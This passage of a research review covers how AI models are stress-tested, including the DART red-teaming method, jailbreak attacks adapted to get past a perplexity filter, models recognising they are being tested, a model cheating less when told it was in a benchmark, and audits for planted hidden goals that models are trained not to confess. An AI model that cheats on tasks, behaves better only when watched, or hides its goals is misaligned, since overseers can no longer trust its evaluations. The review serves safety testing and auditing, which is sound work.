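Suppose the formula requires confidence to stay above 0.5. An answer with confidences of 0.90, 0.80 and 0.55 has a robustness of 0.05. With invented values of $\alpha=10$ and $\beta=0$, its estimated chance of being correct is 62%. A wrong answer whose confidence stays at 0.95 has a robustness of 0.45 and an estimated 99% chance of being correct. Both robustness values measure exactly how far confidence stays above the threshold, but they don't measure how far the answer is from being incorrect.

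Mao and colleagues reduce this gap by searching labelled answers for formulas that separate correct answers from incorrect ones. The formulas for incorrect answers were similar across four benchmarks, but the best thresholds varied from question to question, so the team trained another network to set them. The score therefore uses the rules of temporal logic but is partly learned.

Robustness measures fit physical motion more directly. In *STeP* (Torshizi, Singh and colleagues, 2026), a vision language model turns an instruction for a robot arm into a formula built from a fixed library of conditions. The robot's controller then tries to increase the formula's robustness. If the robot breaks a requirement, a monitor reports which one, when and by how much, so the model can replan. On 49 combinations of tasks and constraints, the system completed 80% safely, compared with 14% for SmolVLA, a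 model that maps instructions and images directly to actions.

Torshizi and colleagues use robustness to avoid failures, but a tester could use the same formulas to look for failures such as collisions and missed deadlines. The formulas would not help with a chatbot that encourages self-harm, because positions and distances can't describe that failure.

### A language model that searches with true robustness

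LLM-Falsifier, which Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues released in September 2026, uses a language model to search for failures instead of testing the model itself. The system under test is a physical simulation with a precise specification. The program gives the model the specification's formula, the names of the inputs, and the ten most recent tests with their robustness. It also gives the model the critical time, the moment that determined the robustness value. The model proposes one new input, the simulator runs it, and the process repeats until robustness falls below zero.

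Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues tested the method on 21 specifications from the 2025 ARCH-COMP falsification competition, using OpenAI's GPT-5 mini. Each tool had ten runs per specification. They ranked tools first by how many runs succeeded and then by the average number of simulations in successful runs. LLM-Falsifier came first on 14 specifications, including two ties, even though they limited it to 100 simulations per run and the other tools could use 1,500. These are some of the results:

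| Specification | Best competition tool | LLM-Falsifier | Random sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| AT1: car speed | 4.8 | 1.0 | No success |
| NNx: neural network controller | 192.3 | 1.0 | No success |
| CCx: chasing cars | 110.5 | 9.0 | 338.1 (7 of 10 runs) |
| CC4: chasing cars | 176.7 | 58.6 (5 of 10 runs) | No success |
| AT54: gear changes | 2.4 | No success | 932.0 (3 of 10 runs) |

The results suggest that a language model can optimize very well when it has a precise objective. If so, some searches on text may make little progress because their scores are imprecise, not because of the models that propose the prompts. For example, EvoTox's attacker model gained little from seeing its toxicity scores.

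The experiment doesn't show that robustness values caused LLM-Falsifier's success. On six specifications, it succeeded with its first simulation in every run, before it had received any robustness value. Exceeding the speed limit, for example, required only the common knowledge that full throttle and no braking make a car go fast. The benchmarks have also been public for years, so some of them may have been covered in the model's training data.

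A comparison of four prompts on the smaller GPT-5 nano separates some of these influences. When the prompt gave only numbered inputs and their robustness, the model needed an average of 25.2 simulations to break the speed limit and failed in one of ten runs. When the prompt also named the throttle and brake and stated the formula, the model succeeded in every run, after an average of 1.4 simulations. Most of the improvement on this specification therefore came from knowledge about cars.

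Feedback mattered more on a harder specification, AT6b, which combines limits on engine speed and car speed. With the names and the formula, the model needed 50.7 simulations and succeeded in nine runs. Adding the car's behaviour over time reduced the number of simulations to 14.2, and adding the critical time reduced it to 9.3, with success in every run. The rules of temporal logic supply the critical time automatically. A judge's single score for a conversation doesn't identify the sentence that mattered, though a tester could ask the judge to point it out.

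More information in the prompt didn't always help. On CC5, one of the chasing-cars specifications, the prompt with unnamed inputs succeeded in all ten runs, after an average of 12.0 simulations. The full prompt succeeded in only seven, after an average of 29.0.

The gear specifications show that true robustness can also be uninformative. Gears change in whole steps, so robustness stays at fixed levels such as 0.5 while the inputs vary, much as a toxicity score stays low across many refusals. With GPT-5 mini, LLM-Falsifier never succeeded on two of the four gear specifications. The flat values can't fully explain these failures, because LLM-Falsifier did well on the other two specifications and the best competition tool solved all four in every run.

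Running fewer simulations doesn't necessarily save time. On the car benchmark, each step with GPT-5 mini took an average of 81.8 seconds, so the method makes most sense when simulations are slow.

All four prompts included robustness, so the comparison can't show how well the model would have done without it. A more direct test would use the same model and 21 specifications but tell the model only whether each simulation passed or failed. Another version could replace robustness with a judge's rating of how dangerous each run looked. If the model then needed many more simulations, the increase would measure how much robustness helps the search compared with the kind of score available for text.

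## What changes when the input is text: distance, likelihood and repeatability

A search needs more than a good score to work. Testers of physical systems can usually also count on small changes to a disturbance having small effects, on having some idea how probable each disturbance is, and on getting the same result when they repeat a test. All three are harder to get when the disturbance is a prompt.

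### Small edits and complete rewordings

A gust of 10.1 metres per second affects an aircraft almost exactly as a gust of 10.0 does, but prompts have no such continuity. Suppose a user asks a model to translate a letter into French and leave out the customer's address. Adding "don't" before "leave out" reverses the instruction about the address, while "a French version of this, minus where the client lives" makes the original request in mostly different words. A distance that counts changed words therefore places the reversed request close to the original and the equivalent one far away.

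Embeddings handle paraphrases better, but they often place a sentence close to its negation, since both are about the same subject. Even a perfect measure of meaning would not be enough, because a model can respond very differently to two requests that mean the same thing. Angell and colleagues found this when they had requests reworded.

A local search makes small changes to the best input it has found, so it gains little if the neighbours of a promising prompt are no more promising than other prompts. Tava's results suggest that how promising a prompt is provides some information about its neighbours, but not much.

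Surrogate models depend on distance even more. Corso and colleagues describe Bayesian optimization, which fits a statistical model, often a Gaussian process, to the tests so far and uses it to choose the next one. In a Gaussian process, the scores of two inputs have a correlation $\rho$, which is high when the inputs are close. An exact test of one input removes a fraction $\rho^2$ of the uncertainty about the other. If the distance measure gives the reversed request a correlation of 0.95 with the original, testing the original appears to remove 90% of the uncertainty about the reversed request, so the search may never try it. If the paraphrase has a correlation of only 0.3, the same test removes 9%, so the search may test the paraphrase too, even though it is nearly a duplicate.

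Physical systems have a milder version of this problem. A car may need several manoeuvres to reach a spot one metre to its side, so straight-line distance can mislead an algorithm that tries to steer the simulation toward untested states. Corso and colleagues describe a fix that replaces straight-line distance with estimated travel time. Testers can estimate travel time from simulations, but nobody has a comparable way to calculate how far apart two prompts are for a given model.

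### Searching close to a given prompt

Nöther, Singla and Radanović (2025), in *Text-Diffusion Red-Teaming of Large Language Models*, made distance an explicit limit on the search. Their method, DART, starts from a reference prompt and looks for a nearby prompt that draws a more toxic answer. It works in four steps:

1. Convert the reference prompt into an embedding.
2. Have a trained network choose a noise vector, and subtract it from the embedding.
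3. Turn the altered embedding back into text with a separate program, which guesses a text, embeds the guess and corrects it repeatedly.
4. Send the new prompt to the target model and score the answer with a toxicity classifier.

Reinforcement learning trains the network to raise the toxicity score. If $\mu$ is the noise vector and $\epsilon$ the budget, the training also penalizes

$$\max(0,\ \|\mu\|_2-\epsilon),$$

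so noise within the budget costs nothing. The distance is therefore the length of a vector in embedding space.

The targets were three older models. The table shows the share of answers that the classifier rated as toxic when the reference prompts came from people who had tried to provoke a chatbot:

| Target model | Unchanged prompts | Budget 0.1 | Budget 0.5 | Budget 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, trained on instructions | 2.3% | 3.8% | 15.4% | 42.0% |
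| Vicuna 7B | 1.6% | 2.5% | 3.9% | 43.2% |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.2% | 0.8% | 1.1% | 3.4% |

Ordinary instructions gave a similar pattern. On Vicuna, the share of toxic answers rose from zero to 0.5%, 3.1% and 45.1% as the budget grew. A conventional attack generator, which received a fixed reward of −10 whenever it strayed too far, did poorly. At its tightest limit, it drew fewer toxic answers from all three models than the unchanged provocative prompts did.

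Nöther and colleagues also read up to 100 toxic exchanges per method and judged whether the answer still related to the reference prompt. For Vicuna and the provocative prompts, 98% of the answers were still related at the smallest budget, 82% at the middle one and 53% at the largest, so much of the success at the largest budget came from changing the subject.

Results in the extended version of the study show that embedding distance tracks meaning only loosely. Cosine similarity, a common measure of closeness between embeddings, is 1 when two embeddings point the same way. When a language model rewrote prompts for Vicuna after seeing a few successful examples, the rewrites had an average similarity of only 0.40 to the originals, but 77% of the toxic answers stayed on topic. DART's prompts at the largest budget were closer to the originals, at 0.48, but only 53% of the toxic answers stayed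 on topic.

The budget also limits only the noise, not the final text. At the smallest budget, average similarity was between 0.86 and 0.92. If the embeddings have length 1, noise within that budget can't lower the similarity below 0.995, so most of the change probably came from turning the embedding back into text. Most of DART's prompts contain typos, grammatical errors or stray words, and this garbling may cause some of the extra toxicity. None of the baselines measured that effect by embedding each prompt and reconstructing it without noise.

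The method is more useful for comparing topics than for guaranteeing that all prompts near a given prompt are safe. With the middle budget, DART often got Vicuna to produce insults or sexual content but rarely succeeded on self-harm, terrorism or private information. A developer can use these results to decide which safeguards to strengthen.

### Where the probability of a prompt comes from

In aircraft testing, the likelihood of an encounter comes from a statistical model fitted to recorded flights. No standard model of this kind exists for prompts. ASTPrompter takes a prompt's likelihood from the target model, so that likelihood changes when the tester switches targets. SCARCE assumes a ratio of attackers to ordinary users, which determines how common attacks are as a group but not which attack is most likely.

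Word statistics from a large body of text do not depend on the target. In *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2025) counted how often each pair of adjacent tokens occurs in a trillion tokens of web pages, books, code and forum posts. They used these counts to compute the perplexity of every run of eight tokens in a prompt. They allowed an attack only if every run stayed below a threshold of 38,276, chosen so that 99.9% of ordinary text passes.

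This filter stopped almost all attacks by GCG and PRS, two methods that search for effective strings of tokens. Boreiko and colleagues then adapted the attacks to the filter. PRS, for example, was limited to changes that passed the filter, and it built them from the 100,000 most common token pairs. Its average success rate across ten models fell from 89% without the filter to 82% with it, and GCG's fell from 28% to 24%. PAIR, in which a language model writes fluent jailbreaks, succeeded 13% of the time either way. Most of the success of GCG and PRS therefore did not depend on text unusual enough to be filtered, and both still succeeded more often than PAIR after they were adapted.

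A stricter threshold, which would reject 5% of ordinary text, kept PRS to about 25% or less on Llama 2 7B in a test with 50 requests. The adapted attack succeeded 62% of the time whether the filter used token counts or Llama's own perplexity, but it needed about 4.5 times as much computation with perplexity.

A prompt made up of common token pairs isn't necessarily likely, however. It can still make no sense, and the counts come from writing in general rather than from what people ask a chatbot. They also favour the languages in the corpus. When Boreiko and colleagues translated 300 harmful requests, the filter rejected 68.7% of the Finnish versions and 29.0% of the German ones, but only 0.3% of the English originals.

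Logs of real use are the closest equivalent to flight records. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took conversations between users and an earlier OpenAI model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had a new model write the next answer. They used the failure rate among these answers to forecast the new model's failure rate after release.

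In 13 comparable cases, a failure became more common or rarer by a factor of at least 1.5. The method predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them, compared with seven for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. Most forecast rates were within a factor of two to five of the real ones. For GPT-5.4, though, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming the previous model's rates would stay the same, partly because many rates had barely changed.

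Outsiders can use WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) repeated the forecasts with about 100,000 WildChat conversations. These forecasts were off by a factor of about three on average, although the conversations were two to three years old. The errors were about 37 times as large for the six kinds of failure most connected with agents as for the rest. WildChat contains few agent tasks, and about two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages.

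A sample of prompts from logs is enough to estimate an average failure rate, but it doesn't assign a probability to a prompt that nobody has sent yet. To search for the most likely failure, a tester would first have to fit a probability model to the logs, as aviation researchers did with radar data.

### Two prompts in opposite order

Suppose a chatbot mostly serves people in Finland, and a tester finds two prompts that make it fail. One is a common question in Finnish, and the other is a fluent English sentence that hardly anyone sends. Each is eight tokens long, and the figures are invented:

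| | Finnish question | English sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity from token-pair counts | 60,000 | 400 |
| Share of logged conversations | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 200,000 |

Eight tokens contain seven adjacent pairs, so the English sentence is $(60{,}000/400)^7$, or about $1.7\times10^{15}$, times as likely as the Finnish question when likelihood is estimated from the token counts. When it is estimated from the logs, the Finnish question is 100 times as likely as the English sentence.

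An adaptive stress test using the token counts would report the English sentence as the most likely failure, and the filter would exclude the Finnish question. The same search using the logs would report the Finnish question. Both calculations are correct, but which failure is most likely depends on the distribution, and only the logs come from this chatbot's users. If the chatbot later opened to customers in Britain, ranking failures by the old logs could also give the wrong order.

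None of these distributions describes how an attacker chooses prompts. An attacker picks a prompt because it works, repeats it as often as necessary and may share it with others. A prompt that ordinary users would send once in a trillion conversations can become common within a day of someone posting it. The adapted attacks on the token filter are a smaller example. When rare token pairs stopped working, the attacker switched to more common ones.

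For adversaries, a tester can set limits instead of probabilities, such as the number of attempts, the amount of computation or the parts of the input that the attacker can change. The tester then checks whether any allowed attack succeeds, which is falsification rather than a search for the most likely failure. An aircraft encounter model also can't be used to estimate how likely a deliberate collision is, because it describes pilots who are flying normally.

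### Random answers and changing models

Corso and colleagues assume that the system and its environment stay fixed, so that only the disturbances affect the outcome. Sampling breaks this assumption because the same prompt can produce different answers even when nothing else changes. If one prompt causes a failure 2% of the time and another 4%, a search needs about 580 answers to each before the difference in failure rates reaches twice its standard error. In a repeatable simulator, one run of each disturbance would be enough to compare them.

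Engineers also have to deal with randomness from sources such as sensor noise and simulators they can't fully control. When they can't fix the random seeds, they can use methods that tolerate random results, such as reinforcement learning or Bayesian optimization.

Engineers also deal with software changes in physical systems, where they test a particular version and test again after an update. With a hosted language model, the company controls the version and may also change the filters and tools around the model. Someone testing through the company's interface may not know that last month's result applies to a different system. Testers can avoid this problem if the model's weights are downloadable, because they can keep an exact copy.

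The test environment can matter as much as the model. Williams and colleagues forecast that GPT-5.4 would misuse its search tool as a calculator in 1.7 of every 100,000 answers, but the real rate was 35.2 per 100,000. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the test environment and the real one. With a perfect copy of the real environment, the largest remaining error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5, even though users' conversations changed between the two models.

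### Models that recognize a test

A language model may also behave differently because its input looks like a test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models can tell tests from real use. It gave 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. Each model answered up to five questions about every transcript, such as whether it came from a test, and the transcript's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test.

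The result is the chance that a randomly chosen test gets a higher score than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing would give 50%, and the models ranged from 76% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 89% for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest model from each of the three companies tested did better than its predecessors.

Some of this ability may come from irrelevant clues. Every model rated real conversations with one Claude model as more realistic than those with other models, and which model wrote the answers explained 11% of the variation in scores for real conversations. Because the study asked the models directly, it doesn't show how often they notice a test unprompted or whether noticing changes what they do. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that internal activations differed between test prompts and real ones in all six models it examined, but this doesn't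 show that their behaviour changes either.

Evidence on how models behave in tests is mixed. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that six models performed worse in safety tests than in comparable real use, the opposite of what one would expect if models behaved better when tested. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test measured changed the results substantially, improving them if the description was correct and worsening them if it was wrong.

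In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tested the effect of adding one line stating that a task belonged to a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The experiment was small, and peralice calls it tentative. With the line added, Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% of runs to 7%, while the earlier Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. This doesn't necessarily conflict with Hsu and Arnesen's result, because the line also hinted at what the benchmark measured.

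Anthropic's own audits suggest that recognizing a test affects a model's behavior, but they don't show how large the effect is. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the company linked test recognition to a concrete choice by Claude Mythos 5.2 in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. Anthropic did not report whether those choices made the model look safer or less safe. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a case in which an outside evaluator declined to give an assessment because the model seemed to recognize the test.

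A model's recognition that it is being tested undermines some results more than others. A model can respond only to its input, so a failure found by a search will recur at the same rate if exactly the same input, including any hidden instructions and tool results, reaches the same model in real use. Generalizing from prompts that look like tests to prompts that don't is harder, and this affects estimated failure rates most.

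Machines can also be built to recognize tests. In 2015, US regulators found that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to detect emissions tests and pollute less during them. Regulators responded by testing cars on the road. The equivalent for language models is to test with real conversations. When Williams and colleagues did this, their models mentioned being in a test about as often as in real use, and much less often than in traditional tests.

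### What a narrower test can restore

Testers can restore several of the original conditions by restricting what they test. If they use a fixed list of changes to a prompt, as Chakraborty and colleagues did with their 240 settings, distance becomes the number of settings that differ. A small distance still doesn't guarantee similar behaviour, but with so few settings a tester can try them all. The search misses any failure that needs a change outside the list. DART kept free text but accepted only prompts of up to 32 tokens, without any earlier conversation, because longer texts are hard to recover from an embedding.

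A known distribution is easiest to get for a single product with good records, but even OpenAI's forecasts mostly covered only part of its traffic. They left out business accounts, API traffic, conversations with attached files and users who had not agreed to share their data. The forecasts may be wrong for the excluded traffic, some of which probably involves quite different work.

Repeatability is the easiest condition to restore on an open-weight model. A tester can freeze the weights and always take the most likely token, as Nöther and colleagues did. But this misses failures that appear only with sampling, including most of those that Angell and colleagues found by drawing 10,000 answers to each request. Sampling with a fixed random seed also makes each answer repeatable, but each seed gives only one of the possible answers.

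Narrowing the test doesn't prevent a model from recognizing that it is being tested, and may make recognition easier, since hundreds of prompts built from one template probably look less like real use than a varied set of conversations. Real conversations reduce this problem, but they lack the short list of settings that made distance easy to define. A tester may therefore need separate tests, using templates to search for failures and real conversations to estimate how often they occur.

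## What a search that finds no failure supports

One failure proves that a model can fail, but a test without failures is harder to interpret. If the tester drew prompts at random, finding no failures puts an upper limit on the failure rate. A guided search gives no such limit, however many prompts it tries. A rare-event estimator gives an estimate of the failure rate, but that estimate can be far too low without looking wrong.

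### Random tests

Suppose a tester draws $n$ prompts independently, collects one answer to each and sees no failure. If the failure probability is $p$, the chance of this result is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit is the value of $p$ at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

If 3,000 tests find no failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 0.1%. A model that failed at that rate would fail about a million times in a billion uses. Lowering the limit to one in a billion would take about three billion tests without a failure.

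Hoeffding's inequality, which Corso and colleagues give for this case, is also valid but much looser when failures are rare. With it, the upper limit on the failure rate after 3,000 clean tests is 2.5%, and lowering that limit to 0.1% takes more than 1.8 million tests.

Any such limit applies only to the distribution that supplied the prompts. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) turned random numbers into 40-token prompts using a language model's vocabulary and embeddings. They counted an answer of at least 20,000 tokens as a failure. Nemotron Nano 9B failed on 54.5% of prompts built with its own vocabulary but on only 0.93% of those built with a small Qwen model's. With the Qwen prompts, 100 random tests would find no failure 39% of the time. Neither failure rate estimates how often the model fails in ordinary use.

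The limit also depends on the judge. If the judge misses half of all failures, 3,000 clean tests support a limit of 0.2% instead of 0.1%. The tests must be independent too. If the 3,000 answers came from 30 prompts, with 100 answers each, up to 9.5% of the prompts in the distribution could still cause a failure every time. A developer who fixes the failures on a set of prompts and reruns the same set can't use the formula either, because the fixes targeted those prompts.

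A tester can learn more from a sample with no failures by measuring each prompt's chance of failure. Jones and colleagues found that $-\log p$, where $p$ is the riskiest prompt's chance of failure, shrinks roughly as a power of the number of prompts. Suppose the riskiest of 100 prompts has a one-in-a-million chance of failure, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 chance. Then $-\log p$ falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. Two more tenfold increases in the number of prompts would bring it to 4.1, which is a 1.7% chance of failure for the riskiest of 100,000 prompts. A test that sampled one answer to each of the first 1,000 prompts would almost certainly have found no failures.

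Jones and colleagues tested these forecasts on requests for instructions to make dangerous substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to predict the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and were too low 34% of the time. The forecasts depend on the prompts in use coming from the same distribution as the test prompts.

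### Guided search

The formula for random tests doesn't apply to a guided search, because each prompt depends on earlier results and the search determines how often each kind of prompt appears. Three thousand attempts might all be variations on one question, especially if training has made the attacker model's prompts less varied.

Finding no failure in 3,000 attempts to cause one is stronger evidence than finding none in 3,000 random prompts if the search is good at finding the kind of failure in question. A clean result can't show that the search is good, and if the score guiding it is flat or misleading, it may do worse than random sampling.

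Software testers have the same problem with fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs. *Assurance in Software Testing* (Böhme, 2018) compares fuzzing to an ecologist's survey of species, with each distinct behaviour of the program as a species. If $f_1$ behaviours have appeared exactly once in $n$ tests, the chance that the next test shows a new behaviour is about $f_1/n$. With 20 such behaviours in a million tests, the chance is about 0.002%. If any failure would count as a new behaviour, the chance that the next test finds a failure is at most about 0.002%.

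This estimate also assumes independent tests from a fixed distribution. In guided fuzzing, the chance of finding a particular bug rises as the search uses results from earlier tests. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) found that estimators designed for unguided fuzzing substantially underestimate the risk in this setting. An engineer who relied on them might stop testing orders of magnitude too early. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) introduced an estimator whose error was up to ten times lower in guided fuzzing, but its theory still assumes a fixed distribution.

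To use these estimates on a language model, a tester would also have to sort the model's answers into kinds. An attacker model that keeps repeating a few prompts would soon stop producing new kinds of answer, so the estimated risk would fall only because the search was stuck.

Böhme points out that such an estimate describes what this fuzzer, or an attacker with a similar one, is likely to find. A tester can support a similar claim about a language model by repeating the whole search. If 20 independent searches, each with a new random seed and starting prompt, find nothing, the 95% upper limit on the chance that another such search succeeds is 14%. This limit applies only to the attack method and budget tested, and doesn't bound how often the model fails in use.

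### What guarantees for physical systems require

For physical systems, some methods can extend test results to untested inputs. The guarantees surveyed in *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026) rely on Lipschitz continuity, a limit on how fast a quantity can change as the input changes. Suppose robustness changes by at most 3 metres for each second earlier or later that the car ahead brakes. If the tested braking times are 0.2 seconds apart, every untested time in the range is within 0.1 seconds of a tested one, so its robustness differs by at most 0.3 metres. If robustness is above 0.3 metres in every test, no braking time in the range causes a failure.

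*Part-X* (Pedrielli, Chotaliya and colleagues, 2021) makes a weaker assumption, that robustness is continuous within local regions. Its algorithm divides the range of inputs into regions and fits a Gaussian process to the robustness values in each. It labels a region safe or unsafe once the prediction is certain enough, and splits the regions that remain uncertain. It then estimates how much of the input space violates the specification, even if no test has failed. To use it, a tester needs a fixed range for each numerical input, a system that gives repeatable results, and a robustness function.

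Prompts don't meet these requirements, because adding one word can reverse the meaning of a request. Pedrielli and colleagues also note that global search algorithms often guarantee convergence to the worst case only in the long run. Even for a car, that guarantee doesn't show that a search with a fixed budget came close to the worst case.

Corso and colleagues describe two measures of how well tests cover the possible disturbances. Dispersion is the radius of the largest untested gap, and star discrepancy compares each region's share of the tests with its share of the total volume. Applying them to prompts therefore requires a way to measure distance and volume. Embeddings could supply both, but prompts with similar embeddings can still get very different answers. Coverage is also hard to achieve in physical systems with many inputs. Testing every combination of just two values for each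 of the 300 numbers in the pedestrian example would take $2^{300}$ runs.

If the list of allowed prompts is short, a tester can try them all, as Chakraborty and colleagues did with their 240 driving prompts. If the model always gives the same answer to the same prompt, finding no failures proves that no prompt on the list causes one. Finding none proves much less if the model samples its answers, because five answers without a failure are still consistent, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to 45% for that prompt.

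### When an estimator misses a group of failures

Importance sampling can estimate a failure rate of zero for a model that does fail, as Wu and Hilton's estimators often did. If 3,000 samples from a proposal distribution contain no failures, the proposal's own failure rate is probably below 0.1%, but the target model could fail much more often in ways that the proposal rarely produces. A tester can guard against this by drawing each answer from the target or the proposal with equal probability. No importance weight can then exceed 2, so if 3,000 samples contain no failures, the target's failure rate is probably below about 0.2%.

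An estimate above zero can also miss most of the failures. Suppose a car fails if a sensor reads more than 4 standard deviations too high or more than 3.5 too low. If the errors are normally distributed, these failures have probabilities of 0.000032 and 0.00023, respectively. A tester who knows only about the high readings centres the proposal on them and draws 10,000 samples. The estimate will be about 0.000032, with a measured error of around 2%, but the true failure probability is about eight times as high.

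Testers usually look for three warning signs, but only one of them would help here:

- **Few effective samples.** The failing samples would have an effective sample size of about 1,800, which looks healthy.
- **Disagreement between repeated runs.** The runs would agree, because the proposal produces a reading low enough to fail only about three times in 100 trillion samples.
- **Different answers from different proposals.** A proposal centred on low readings would give an estimate seven times as high, which would reveal the problem.

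*Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (2020) proves that a missed region can have this effect even though importance sampling is correct on average. Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems*, call the result "dangerous under-estimation". They suggest estimating an upper limit instead, using a classifier that never labels a failure as safe. This works if a failing input always still fails when any of its values is raised, but words in a prompt have no comparable order.

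For a language model, one proposal might weaken refusals while another encourages role-play. If their estimates differ by more than sampling error, at least one proposal has missed something, but even if the estimates agree, both proposals may have missed the same failures.

Direct sampling is a stronger check where failures are common enough to measure. Eshra and colleagues ran their rare-event estimator five times in each of four settings and compared each setting's average with direct sampling. All four averages fell within the 95% intervals. Eshra and colleagues claim accuracy only for the range of probabilities they checked this way.

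### Planting known failures

A tester can measure how good a search is by training failures into models and counting how many the search finds. Software testers similarly insert small faults into a program to see whether their tests catch them.

The search's detection rate determines how strongly a clean result counts as evidence against a hidden problem. Suppose a tester initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has a hidden problem, and the search never raises false alarms. A clean result lowers that chance to 9% if the search detects 90% of such problems, but only to 47% if it detects 13%.

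Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025) measured detection rates for AI agents that investigate other models. One agent had to discover a goal that a model had been trained to hide. The agent could chat with the model, search its training data and examine its internal activations. It succeeded in 13% of single runs, and often failed because it fixated on an early guess. Combining the findings of many runs raised the success rate to 42%. With that detection rate in the calculation above, a clean result would lower the chance of a hidden problem from 50% to 37%.

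If runs were independent and the combining step always recognised a correct finding, four runs would be enough to reach 43%. Many runs did no better, which suggests that they tended to make the same mistakes or that the combining step overlooked some correct findings.

A second agent held hundreds of conversations in parallel and found seven of ten planted behaviours. With only ten behaviours, the 95% interval for its detection rate is about 35% to 93%. People also had to review the many suspicious conversations it produced.

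*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test that uses 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Each has one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering the user or subtly favouring Russia's interests. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools. A run succeeded if any of its ten final guesses described the planted behaviour.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Successful runs |
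|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper model writing varied prompts | 58.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing tool | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's activations toward honesty | 22.3% |

Extra tools sometimes made the agent perform worse. For example, steered models often generated confessions to problems they didn't have, and the agent followed these false leads.

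Detection also depended on the behaviour. With chat alone, the agent found a strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a habit of deferring to mistaken users in only 17. With the Petri transcripts, it found the first in 37 runs and the second in 41. An average detection rate can therefore hide a kind of failure that the search nearly always misses.

### Why planted failures may be easier or harder to find

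How Sheshadri and colleagues planted a behaviour strongly affected the results. Averaged across tools, the success rate was highest, at 51.3%, for models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. It was lowest, at 22.2%, for models that had learned from example conversations and then had stronger training against confessing. Nobody knows which group is closer to a model with a natural failure.

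Planted failures may be easier to find because narrow training changes a small and recognisable part of the model, while a natural failure may be spread more widely. The agent in *AuditBench* was also told that every model had something to find, so it never had to decide whether a model was clean. In a real audit, its ten guesses would include many false alarms. Anthropic had another advantage because it developed its investigator on the same hidden-goal task that it used for testing.

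But a planted behaviour can be harder to find than a natural one. Sheshadri and colleagues trained their models not to admit to the planted behaviours, whereas many natural failures, such as made-up facts, are not deliberately hidden. The base model's own flaws can also distract an investigator from the planted behaviour.

Neither study shows how well a search finds failures that occur once in a million answers. To measure that, a tester could plant the same failure at several known frequencies and record the frequency below which the search misses it. The planted failure should also resemble the failures that the original search looked for and did not find.

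### What to report

Böhme describes a certification scheme for medical devices that required fuzzing but didn't specify how much was enough, so individual researchers decided from experience. A report of a clean search on a language model should give readers enough information to judge this for themselves:

- the model version, sampling settings, hidden instructions and tools;
- the definition of failure, and how often the judge misses one;
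- the source of the prompts, and what the search could change;
- the number of independent prompts and of answers to each;
- for random tests, the upper limit and the distribution it applies to;
- for guided search, the method, budget, number of separate runs and variety of prompts tried;
- for rare-event estimates, the effective sample size, the results of repeated runs and other proposals, and the lowest probability checked by direct sampling;
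- the share of planted failures that the same search found, listed by type and frequency;
- any earlier searches that did find failures, and what the developer changed afterwards.
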